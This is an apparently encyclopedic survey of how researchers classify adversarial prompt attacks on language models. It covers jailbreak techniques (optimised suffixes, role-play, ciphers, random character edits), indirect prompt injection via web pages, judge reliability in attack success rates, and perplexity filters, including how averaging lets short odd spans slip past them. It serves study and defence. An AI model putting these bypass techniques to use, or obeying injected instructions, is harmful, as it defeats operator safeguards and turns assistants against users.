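# Taxonomies of adversarial prompt attacks on language models

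## What adversarial prompts are and how they can be classified

An adversarial prompt is an input written or computed to make a language model behave in a way its operator does not want. The unwanted behaviour may be a dangerous answer, a leaked secret, an action nobody asked for or a wrong result. Researchers have classified these inputs many times but have not settled on one scheme. In a survey, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) count more than a dozen taxonomies with incompatible starting points, including the attacker's access to the model, how the text reaches the model and the training failure behind the attack.

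### Tokens, safety training and refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In its first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, and it later writes its replies by repeatedly making the same kind of prediction. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* that this training rewards accurate prediction of internet text, including its abuse and bias, while users want a model that follows instructions helpfully and safely.

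Developers narrow the gap with further training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model towards responses that score well. This safety training teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. But a refusal is just a likely continuation of the prompt, and a different prompt can make another continuation more likely. Operators therefore often add filters and classifiers outside the model, which an attacker may also have to get past.

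### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and other cases

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would normally refuse. A prompt injection consists of adversarial instructions that override those of the operator or user.

Damianakis and Psounis describe injection by splitting everything the model reads into three parts, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and web pages. The model should obey s and u and treat d as material to work on. But all three reach the model as tokens, and any token can influence what the model does next. An injection is direct if the attacker puts instructions into u and indirect if the attacker puts them into d. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)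 notes that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user. An indirect injection, by contrast, can make an assistant act against a user who has done nothing unusual. Such attacks also occur outside laboratories, and Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, and authors disagree about where to draw the line between them.

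Seven examples show how much ground the wider term covers.

- **Optimised nonsense suffix:** a program searches for a string of seemingly unrelated tokens that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request.
- **Optimised fluent prompt:** a program searches for a prompt that works and also reads like ordinary prose.
- **Role-play request:** the attacker asks the model to play a character, or enter a fictional situation, in which the forbidden answer would seem to be in order.
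- **Encoded request:** the attacker writes a harmful request in a cipher or unusual script that the model can decode and a filter may miss.
- **Typing errors:** the attacker misspells a few words, and a model that sorts texts into categories changes its answer although a human reader would not.
- **Irrelevant sentence:** the attacker adds a sentence with no bearing on a problem, and a model that reasons in steps goes wrong.
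- **Instruction planted in a web page:** the attacker leaves a command in a page, and an assistant reading that page for someone else carries it out.

The suffix, the fluent prompt, the role-play and the encoding are normally classed as jailbreaks, and the planted instruction is an indirect injection. The typing errors and the irrelevant sentence are neither, since there is no refusal to bypass or instruction to override. They belong to an older line of work. Shayegani and colleagues note that most attacks on earlier language systems targeted models that classify text rather than generate it.

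### The formal definition of a jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, define a jailbreak in three steps. Take a harmful request P that a safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T, which may append a suffix, wrap the request in a story or encipher it, and so obtains a new prompt P′. The model answers P′ with a response R. A judge, meaning a person or model that decides whether an attack has worked, then compares R with P:

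P′ = T(P);  R = M(P′);  the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true.

The judge receives the original request P, not the transformed prompt P′. Xu and colleagues explain that T can change the wording so much that P′ no longer shows what the attacker originally requested. For example, if P′ asks for a scene in which a chemist explains her work, a harmless scene would satisfy P′ without fulfilling the original request. If P′ were encoded, the judge would first have to decode it. Comparing R with P lets the judge apply the same test however T changes the prompt.

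Measured results depend heavily on whether the judge is given the full adversarial prompt or the original request. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) judged the same set of about 400 saved responses both ways. The responses came from one target model, Qwen3-8B, under one attack, which recasts a harmful request as an analysis task with an invented role. The judge was the HarmBench classifier, an automated judge that takes a description of a behaviour and a response. When the description was the full adversarial prompt, the classifier marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on which assistant model had helped to write the attack. When the description was the original request, it marked 3% to 18% as harmful.

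The lower figures may still be wrong. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was given only the responses and counted 27% to 61% as harmful, including many that HarmBench had judged harmless when given the original request. Hong and colleagues suggest that a judge given the adversarial prompt may mistake the prompt's harmfulness for the response's, while a judge given only the original request may miss a response that answers the disguised version. They had no human labels to check either explanation. The definition looks sound as a statement of what success means, but a given classifier may apply it badly.

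It is also limited to requests P that the model would refuse, so it excludes the typing errors and the irrelevant sentence, which start from an acceptable input.

### Attack success rate and the attacker's access

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. With S = 1 for a success and S = 0 for a failure, over N attempts:

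ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

Xu and colleagues' formula for this score passes P′ to the judge, which contradicts their own definition of a jailbreak. This may be a notation error, but the HarmBench results show why implementing the formula as written would be a serious mistake.

An attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. Attacks that use languages with little training data had a mean ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged the responses by a published scoring guide. Keyword matching looks for stock phrases of refusal, so it can count a useless answer as a success and miss a harmful one that opens with a warning. Repeated sampling also affects the ASR. In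 a separate experiment, they sampled 100 responses to each harmful request with no attack applied and still got an ASR of 100% from keyword matching and 50% from the Qwen3 judge.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) puts the problem in general terms by separating the true criterion of success from the judge that stands in for it. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is

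measured ASR = t·a + f·(1 − a).

If a = 10%, t = 90% and f = 20%, for example, the measured ASR is 9% + 18% = 27%. This is nearly three times the true rate, and two-thirds of the measured successes are errors. The bias does not necessarily cancel out when researchers compare two models, because a judge may err more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

Results also depend on what the attacker can access. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how small changes in the input would shift the output. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can still watch for refusals, revise the prompt and try again. Hong and colleagues add a gray-box setting, where the attacker has partial signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

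An attacker's access to a model limits how they can search for an adversarial prompt, but not where they can send it afterwards. An attacker who lacks the necessary access to a target can develop the prompt on a substitute model, and it sometimes works on the target too. Xu and colleagues tested prompts made against four models on three others, and average success rates ranged from about 4% to 43% across 13 attacks. The three receiving models were fairly small and open-weight, so these rates are weak evidence about the best-defended systems of 2026. They still show that "white-box" describes how a prompt was found better than it describes the prompt itself.

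### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy is a set of classes with rules for assigning things to them. Its most basic use for adversarial prompts is to standardize names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 papers and were left with 2,521 distinct groups after merging duplicates and aliases. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to search for an adversarial suffix, appeared under 29 names. Counting each name as a separate attack would greatly overstate the variety. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offer their taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides.

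Taxonomies also help testers choose which prompts to try, since they can't try them all. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible strings of 50 tokens. Testers can use the classes to spread their sample over different kinds of attack instead of testing many rewordings of one trick. This only works if the classes reflect differences that affect how the model responds.

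Taxonomies can also help defenders choose defences. Iyer and colleagues classify techniques by the layer of defence they bypass, so knowing an attack's class identifies the layer to examine. Obfuscation bypasses input filtering, persuasion bypasses safety training, and indirect injection crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

### Axes and classes

An axis is one property by which researchers classify attacks independently of their other properties. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) use two axes, technique and intent. They treat these as independent because one technique can serve several harms and several techniques can produce the same harm. For example, a role-play request might aim at abusive text or at a leaked system prompt, and the technique is the same in both cases although the intent differs.

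Classes on an axis are mutually exclusive if no attack falls into more than one, and exhaustive if every attack falls into at least one. Iyer and colleagues chose their grid of four targets and six techniques to meet both conditions for the papers they had collected. A scheme that covers every known attack can still fail to cover a new one. Adding an "other" class would make any scheme exhaustive, but the class would give no information about the attacks in it.

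Making classes mutually exclusive is harder because attackers combine techniques. For example, a role-play request may also be written in cipher. Xu and colleagues classify such an attack only by its dominant mechanism, which discards information about the others. *JailBound* (2026) has a separate class for hybrids, which records that an attack is mixed but not which techniques it combines. Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies. Damianakis and Psounis define their classes to be disjoint and also allow a single attack to have several labels. Multiple labels preserve the most information, but the class counts then add up to more than the number of attacks.

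### Method, prompt and purpose

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from putting three different things into one list: the search method that found a prompt, the prompt itself and the attacker's purpose. Iyer and colleagues separate these when they classify GCG. They list GCG as a method for generating attacks, and they list the adversarial suffix it produces as a separate entry. In their grid, which sorts by target and technique, they place GCG where its output belongs, under obfuscation aimed at bypassing safety training. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar distinction. They classify only how the injected text is built, and exclude the search method, the goal and the delivery route by which the text reaches the model.

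The seven examples differ on these criteria as follows. The search method listed for each is the typical one, since a person can write by hand much of what a program can find.

| Example | Search method | Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | Automated, often with gradients | Request followed by unrelated tokens | Content the model would refuse |
| Fluent prompt | Automated, with a demand for readable text | Ordinary prose | Content the model would refuse |
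| Role-play request | Written by hand | Fictional frame | Content the model would refuse |
| Encoded request | Fixed rule of conversion | Cipher or unusual script | Content the model would refuse |
| Typing errors | Trial of small edits | Misspelled text | Wrong category |
| Irrelevant sentence | Written by hand or automated | Sound problem with an addition | Wrong answer |
| Planted instruction | Written by hand or automated | Command inside a web page | Action the user did not request |

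Classifying attacks by purpose alone would group the nonsense suffix with the role-play request, although they have almost nothing in common as text. Classifying them by search method could group the suffix with the fluent prompt, although a filter for strange-looking input would treat the two quite differently.

Classifying attacks by purpose also requires distinguishing what the attacker wanted from what happened. Rao and colleagues classify intent and observed effect separately because the two can differ. In their example, an attack meant to extract the system prompt instead causes the system to stop producing output.

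Even careful taxonomies can mix different bases of classification, as Xu and colleagues' seven types of jailbreak do. Their "LLM-based" type is defined by how prompts are searched for, "shuffle-based" by how the text is edited, "multi-round" by delivery over several turns, and "flaw-based" by a weakness in the model. A prompt that another language model composes and delivers over five turns fits "LLM-based" and "multi-round" equally well, and the rule of classifying by dominant mechanism does not clearly settle which to choose.

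## Classification by the unit of text altered

An attacker can change individual letters or words in a prompt, or rewrite the whole prompt. The perturbation level is the unit of text that the attacker alters. Researchers who attacked text classifiers in the late 2010s worked at several levels, while those who study jailbreaks now mostly distinguish two. The newer scale measures something different from the older one, although it resembles a simplified version of it.

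### The older scale

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the older scale to instructions for language models. The table illustrates the scale's four levels with a harmless instruction.

| Level | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (Original) | Nothing | Decide whether this film review is positive or negative. |
| Character | Misspells words | Decide whether this flim review is positive or negative. |
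| Word | Swaps in near-synonyms | Decide whether this movie review is positive or negative. |
| Sentence | Adds irrelevant text | Decide whether this film review is positive or negative. Grass is green. |
| Meaning | Rewords the whole instruction | Is the opinion of this film positive, or is it negative? |

Zhu, Wang and colleagues call the last level "semantic", a confusing name because the rewording should preserve meaning. They produced these prompts by having GPT-4 write versions of an English instruction in six other languages, then translating those versions into English.

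The levels are also less distinct than they appear in the table. One of the two sentence-level methods in PromptRobust adds random strings of letters and digits rather than sentences. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) groups typing errors with word-level changes, while *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them lexical. The same misspelt word is therefore classed as character-level, word-level or lexical, depending on the paper.

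### Staying close to the original

The older scale comes with a condition: the altered text must stay close to the original. Zhu, Wang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max over δ ∈ C of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ).

Here P is the instruction, x is a text for the model to process, such as a film review, and y is the right answer. The attacker's change to the instruction is δ, and C is the set of changes the test allows. The model f responds to the changed instruction and the text together, and L measures how wrong the response is. The sum runs over every text in a dataset, so the attacker is looking for one changed instruction that causes as many wrong answers as possible.

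The most difficult part is C, the requirement that the altered prompt stay close to the original. Without it, the attacker could replace the instruction with a question about the capital of France, and the model's correct answer would be counted as an error on every film review. A changed answer is an error only if the right answer has stayed the same, which C is meant to ensure.

One measure of closeness is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Changing "film" to "flim" takes two replacements, so the distance is 2. PromptRobust allows a distance of up to 30 for one of its character-level methods. That limit is generous, since one of the paper's example instructions is about 90 characters long and a third of it could change.

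Another measure is similarity of meaning. A program converts the two texts into vectors u and v (lists of numbers) and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. PromptRobust requires a result of at least 0.8 or 0.84 for three of its four character-level and word-level methods. Some changes in meaning still pass. In one of the paper's examples, a word-level method changed an instruction to calculate the "answer" into one to calculate the "address".

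Zhu, Wang and colleagues asked five people to compare a sample of 100 altered instructions with the originals. The reviewers found at least 85% acceptable. One instruction they rejected told the model to "pause" between "positive" and "negative" where the original had said to choose. The researchers left sentence-level attacks out of the review on the grounds that these keep the original wording in place.

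Romanou and colleagues accept a change, whatever its edit distance, if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the kinds most likely to cause trouble, such as typing errors and deleted words. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. This is a better test than edit distance because it directly checks what a small distance was meant to guarantee.

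Edit distance can be a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed, especially when the edit alters a number. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues swapped adjacent characters in a tenth of the words in school maths problems. Among problems that models had previously solved, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases where a swap hit a number and in 33% of the others. They describe their edits as preserving meaning, but a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the right answer, so a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Some of the measured damage is therefore probably a fault of the test, though much of it isn't, since models also failed in a third of the cases where no number was altered.

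Synonym swaps cause similar trouble. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers, and swapping synonyms into those answers hurt its reliability more than typing or scanning errors did. In some of the failures the researchers examined, the swap had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, so the model may have been right to mark those answers down.

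### What PromptRobust found

PromptRobust was first called PromptBench, a name that now belongs to a software library by some of the same researchers. The library's paper, *PromptBench* (2023), describes the four levels as simulations of mistakes that ordinary users make. From the start, Zhu, Wang and colleagues borrowed attack methods to test how models cope with careless or unusual wording, not to obtain harmful content.

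They began with nine models and dropped three that performed too poorly even on unaltered instructions. The other six faced seven attack methods on 13 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, grammar, translation and mathematics. This produced 4,788 altered prompts. The score is a relative drop:

drop = 1 − (performance with the altered instruction / performance with the original).

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is therefore a drop of 25%. A negative drop means that the alteration helped.

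| Level | Method | All six models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| Word | TextFooler | 31% | 32% | 18% |
| Word | BertAttack | 33% | 34% | 27% |
| Sentence | CheckList | 12% | 7% | −2% |
| Sentence | StressTest | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Meaning | Translation | 22% | 26% | 3% |

Word-level attacks did the most damage. The paper's results section gives their average effect as 33%, which matches the detailed figures, though its introduction gives 39%. Results varied widely, with most standard deviations at least as large as the averages. Vicuna, an early open-weight model, lost 69% on average, while UL2, an older Google model, lost 8%. Vicuna's figure means little, because the model scored only 21% on a two-way sentiment task before anyone altered the instruction.

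GPT-4's low figures might considerably understate its vulnerability. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested it with prompts developed against ChatGPT. Such prompts transfer poorly to other models. BertAttack's prompts for ChatGPT lowered UL2's performance by only 8% and T5-large's by 5%.

It is also unclear how much of the performance drop from word-level attacks came from instructions whose meaning had changed. In a further test, GPT-4 received altered instructions along with texts that other researchers had deliberately made difficult. Its accuracy on the two-way sentiment task, where guessing would give about 50%, fell to 2% with TextFooler's instructions and to 0% with BertAttack's. A score of zero suggests that the instruction no longer elicited the expected labels, rather than that GPT-4 misread every review. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues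 recalculated their main results without the prompts that failed to preserve meaning and report that the drops remained considerable.

### Results on newer models

PromptRobust searched for the most harmful edits to a reusable instruction and left the question alone. Later tests alter the question itself, mostly at random or by a fixed rule. Because the methods differ, comparing the results can't show whether models have become more robust since 2023, but the later results show that typing errors still cause mistakes.

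Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put errors into a tenth of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. Typos that replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, a relative drop of about 10%. With reasoning mode on, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, a relative drop of about 16%. These tests used only 100 questions from each set, so the gap between the modes could be partly noise. The smaller open-weight models lost 11 to 15 points to the same kind of typo. Adding fillers such as "um" made the prompts longer but barely changed those models' accuracy.

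Romanou and colleagues report the following results for two commercial models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the worst change in that group lowered the original score.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
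| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Surface damage to the text reduced both models' performance most. Paraphrasing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 or most of the open-weight models in the same study. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write the paraphrases and note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. A method that searched for the most damaging synonym, as PromptRobust's did, might produce a different ranking.

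In *LANTERN* (2026), typing errors consistently lowered the accuracy of open-weight models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but two small Gemma models scored higher with the errors than without them on a harder version of the test. *LANTERN* found no clear relation between a model's size and its robustness.

The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under the worst word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *TREAT* (2025), which altered computer code without changing what it does, found a much larger benefit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning, lost no more than 3% on average, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, lost over 20%. The most damaging change to the code was adding a misleading comment. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model reject a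 comment that contradicts the code, but doesn't help it recover a number that a typing error has destroyed.

### Token-level and prompt-level jailbreaks

Work on jailbreaks generally uses a different scale. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) divides attacks into token-level and prompt-level. Token-level attacks search directly over strings of tokens by changing, inserting or optimising tokens. Prompt-level attacks work on meaning or instructions and usually produce more natural text, whether a person or another language model writes it.

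The first class is defined by what the attacker searches through and the second mainly by what the text conveys, so the two do not form a single scale. A program could search through tokens and produce a natural-sounding instruction, which would fit both definitions.

The newer scale also drops the closeness constraint. For GCG, the standard token-level attack, Najmuldeen and Mousavi write the search for a suffix s as

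min over s ∈ Vᴷ of −log p( y* | q ⊕ s ).

The attacker appends the suffix s to the request q and tries to maximize the probability of y*, a compliant opening to the reply. The suffix can be any string in Vᴷ, the set of all strings of K tokens from the model's vocabulary V. The older formula had C in place of Vᴷ, where C contained only changes that kept the instruction close to the original.

In a test with film reviews, the altered instruction must resemble the original, because otherwise nobody can say what the right answer is. Jailbreaks lack this constraint because they have no right answer to preserve. Under the definition by Xu and colleagues, the attacker succeeds if the response fulfils the original request, however strange the prompt looks, so the check on meaning applies to the output rather than the input. The attacker also does not usually need to fool a human reader, since the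 attacker is typically the user.

Some jailbreaks must still meet constraints of other kinds. For instance, an attacker may want fluent text to get past a perplexity filter, but that text can be very different from the original request.

A table in the survey by Xu and colleagues lists the granularity of 34 jailbreak methods, meaning the level at which each method creates its prompt. Eight are token-level, 23 are prompt-level and three are both. All 23 prompt-level methods need only black-box access. Of the other 11, six need white-box access, three use a substitute model and two need neither.

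The granularity column adds little to the table's main classification, which sorts attacks into seven types by how they work. Five of those types are entirely prompt-level and one is entirely token-level. The remaining type, which exploits gradients and output probabilities, contains six token-level methods and three that are both token-level and prompt-level. In most cases, then, one can predict an attack's granularity from its type. The counts cover the methods that Xu and colleagues chose to list and don't measure how often anyone uses them.

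### The linguistic scale

Rao and colleagues take their levels from linguistics instead. They divide jailbreak techniques into five groups:

- **Orthographic:** the attacker changes the script, encoding or spelling, for example by writing the request in a code.
- **Lexical:** the attack depends on particular words or strings. Rao and colleagues put GCG's suffixes here.
- **Morpho-syntactic:** the attack exploits the structure of the text, for example by leaving a sentence unfinished so that the model completes it.
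- **Semantic:** the attack depends mainly on what the text means. Examples are a direct order to disregard earlier instructions and a set of misleading worked examples.
- **Pragmatic:** the attack depends on context beyond the literal meaning, as in role-play, repeated pleading or a harmful task disguised as another one.

Rao and colleagues say that they use these terms by analogy and not always as linguists would. This matters most for "semantic". In PromptRobust, a semantic-level change rewords an instruction without changing its meaning, whereas for Rao and colleagues, a semantic attack gives the model a new meaning to act on, such as an instruction that contradicts the operator's. Two researchers could therefore both report results for "semantic attacks" without testing any of the same attacks.

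The five groups separate many attacks that the two-level scale puts in one category. A role-play, an unfinished sentence and a direct order are all prompt-level, but they fall into three different linguistic groups. However, the groups no longer describe a unit of text. The orthographic group describes what the attacker changed, while the semantic and pragmatic groups describe which ability of the model the attack exploits, which partly explains why the attack works.

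It is also not always clear which group a technique belongs in. Rao and colleagues sort the techniques from an earlier taxonomy into their own groups, and they list poems and style injection (making the model answer in an imposed style) as both orthographic and pragmatic. They allow an attack to combine techniques, but they don't explain what is orthographic about a poem, even though changing the form of a request does not change its script or spelling.

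### Random character edits and ciphers

The "level" assigned to a jailbreak does not always match the unit of text it alters. Some jailbreaks make random changes to the characters of a request and try many altered copies until one succeeds. Xu and colleagues classify Best-of-N, the best-known method of this kind, as token-level, although it changes characters. Other jailbreaks, such as CipherChat, write the request in a cipher. Xu and colleagues classify CipherChat as prompt-level, although it changes nearly every character.

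Character edits could reasonably be called token-level, because a model processes tokens, not letters, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into several unusual tokens. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of this fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer would become wrong. Their other evidence is more mixed. In one experiment, they compared prompts containing wrong-key typos with prompts padded with ordinary words to the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 64.2% with the typos and 66.2% with the padding, a small difference on 500 questions. Prompts with swapped letters contained just as many fragments as those with wrong-key typos, but their accuracy was 68.2%, higher than with the padding.

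In another experiment, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues imitated the errors of text-scanning software. These errors broke words into more fragments than swapped letters did, but they reduced accuracy less. Accuracy on maths problems was 95% with clean text, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters. The researchers conclude that fragments do harm mainly when they are unfamiliar to the model. The figures come from only 100 questions, but they fit the general pattern that the effect of changing characters depends on the resulting tokens.

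This argument applies too broadly, because ciphers and role-plays also change the tokens, and far more of them. If "token-level" means that the attack alters the tokens the model reads, every attack in the table is token-level.

Readability does not account for the published labels, though it may be the intended difference between random edits, which leave the request readable, and a cipher, which hides it. Xu and colleagues describe the type that contains Best-of-N as keeping the prompt intact for human readers. But their prompt-level class also includes DAN, a family of role-play prompts, and a role-play can leave the request readable.

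### Three meanings of "level"

Researchers use "level" for at least three things: the unit the attacker edits, the unit the attacker searches over, and the unit whose meaning changes. The table classifies four kinds of jailbreak in each of these senses. It labels random character edits as linguistic based on the definitions of Rao and colleagues, which predate Best-of-N.

| Attack | Unit edited | Unit searched over | What changes in meaning | Two-level label | Linguistic label |
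|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Tokens after the request | Tokens | Nothing in the request | Token | Lexical |
| Random character edits | Some characters | Whole altered copies | Nothing intended | Token | Orthographic |
| Cipher | Nearly every character | None, as the rule is fixed | Nothing, once decoded | Prompt | Orthographic |
| Role-play | Text around the request | Whole prompts | The situation | Prompt | Pragmatic |

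No single column reproduces the two-level labels. Grouping by the unit edited puts random edits with ciphers, as the linguistic scale does. Grouping by the unit searched over puts random edits with role-play, because the attacker tries out complete prompts in both cases, and leaves the cipher without a level. Grouping by change of meaning separates only role-play from the rest. The two-level scale works well for GCG, where the attacker edits and searches over tokens, and for prompts that a person or model composes as a whole. It does not consistently classify attacks where the unit edited differs from the unit searched over.

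*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares edits to characters, tokens and words in fairly small models, points out that two edits can change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the computation. Classifying edits by the parts they disrupt would add a fourth meaning of "level" rather than settle which meaning to use, and nobody could determine an edit's level in this sense without access to the model's internals.

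For classifying prompts, "unit of text altered" is most useful when it means the unit edited, which can be identified by comparing the original request with the altered prompt. The unit searched over is also worth recording, but it is a property of the search method and may not be identifiable from the finished prompt.

Classifying by the unit edited puts random character edits and ciphers in the same class, but they are clearly different attacks because they change the text by different amounts. Replacing three letters of a 60-letter request gives an edit distance of 3, while a cipher that replaces every letter can give a distance of up to 60. A person can probably still read the first but would have to decode the second. Jailbreak researchers did not need closeness measures to limit how much an attack changes the text, but these measures would still help them describe attacks.

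Classifying attacks by the unit of text altered would need more than one measure of how much an attack changes a prompt. Adding a long role-play around a request produces a large edit distance even though the request itself is unchanged. A program that scores similarity of meaning might rate a ciphered request as unrelated to the original because it can't read the cipher.

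## Classification by fluency

Researchers often classify attacks by how closely they resemble ordinary writing, which is the main difference between the nonsense suffix and the fluent prompt from the opening section. They usually measure this resemblance by perplexity, which a program can compute without a human reader.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The model goes through the text in order and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

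perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. For n tokens, it is the nth root of the product of the n values of 1/p. Tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each give a perplexity of 1000, which means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 1000 equally likely options.

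A perplexity score depends on the model that computes it as well as on the text, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they come from the same model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, still tested attacks against a filter that used a version of GPT-2 and a cut-off of 1000. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers typically compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders more often use one separate model for every prompt.

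Because perplexity is an average, a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short odd one. Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5000. The whole prompt scores exp((60 × log 20 + 20 × log 5000) / 80), or about 80. A filter with a cut-off of 1000 would let it through, although a quarter of it looks nothing like normal text.

Defenders can avoid this by scoring the prompt in windows (short runs of tokens) and rejecting it if any window scores too high. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, cut prompts into consecutive chunks of 10 tokens. In the example, two chunks would fall entirely within the odd part and score 5000. But chunks can miss a shorter odd part. If it were 10 tokens long and half of it fell in each of two chunks, both chunks would score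 only about 316, the square root of 20 × 5000. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, instead move a window of W tokens along the prompt one token at a time and keep the highest score:

MaxPPL = max over t of exp( −(1/W) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), with i running from t to t + W − 1.

With W = 10, some window would cover the odd part exactly and score 5000.

### Four properties

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* describes perplexity as a measure of "readability and fluency", which combines distinct properties. An attack may have low perplexity, be readable to a person, be coherent with the request it accompanies, or be inconspicuous to someone checking for attacks, and it can have any of these properties without some of the others.

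Text can have low perplexity without being readable. When Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG, some prompts still ended in the row of exclamation marks that the search starts with. These prompts had a perplexity below 18, because repetition is easy to predict. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes suffixes that are nonsense, like GCG's, but have lower perplexity because they consist largely of formatting tokens.

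Readable text also often has high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of three short sentences. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1045. The last is easy to read and means the same as the first, but a filter with a cut-off of 1000 would reject it while accepting "This film is bad", which means the opposite.

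A phrase added to an input can be readable but still not fit the text around it. *LinkPrompt* (2024) produces natural-sounding phrases that make a model misclassify any text they are attached to. Because the same phrase has to work on any input, its content is unrelated to the input.

Human judges determine whether an attack is inconspicuous. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacks are meant to raise the score that a judge model gives a response. Sixteen annotators who knew what attacks to expect labelled responses as attacked or not. They spotted 95% to 100% of the responses into which the attacker had inserted a formulaic sequence, such as an appeal to authority or popular opinion. Another attack puts a preamble before the instructions given to the model that writes the response, without editing the response itself. The annotators labelled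 14% of these responses as attacked, compared with 12% of unattacked responses.

### The first perplexity filters

Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 prompts with GCG and found that nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1000. They also collected 79 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity resembled that of ordinary text. Their classifier, which used perplexity and prompt length, caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test data and none of the 23 human-written ones.

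Perplexity alone would reject too many harmless prompts, so the filter also used length. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English all raised perplexity, and some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, whereas prompts with an adversarial suffix are long, so perplexity and length together separated the two groups well.

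Jain and colleagues tested filters on five open-weight models. They set the cut-off at the highest score of any unmodified request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filter therefore detected odd text rather than harm. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one.

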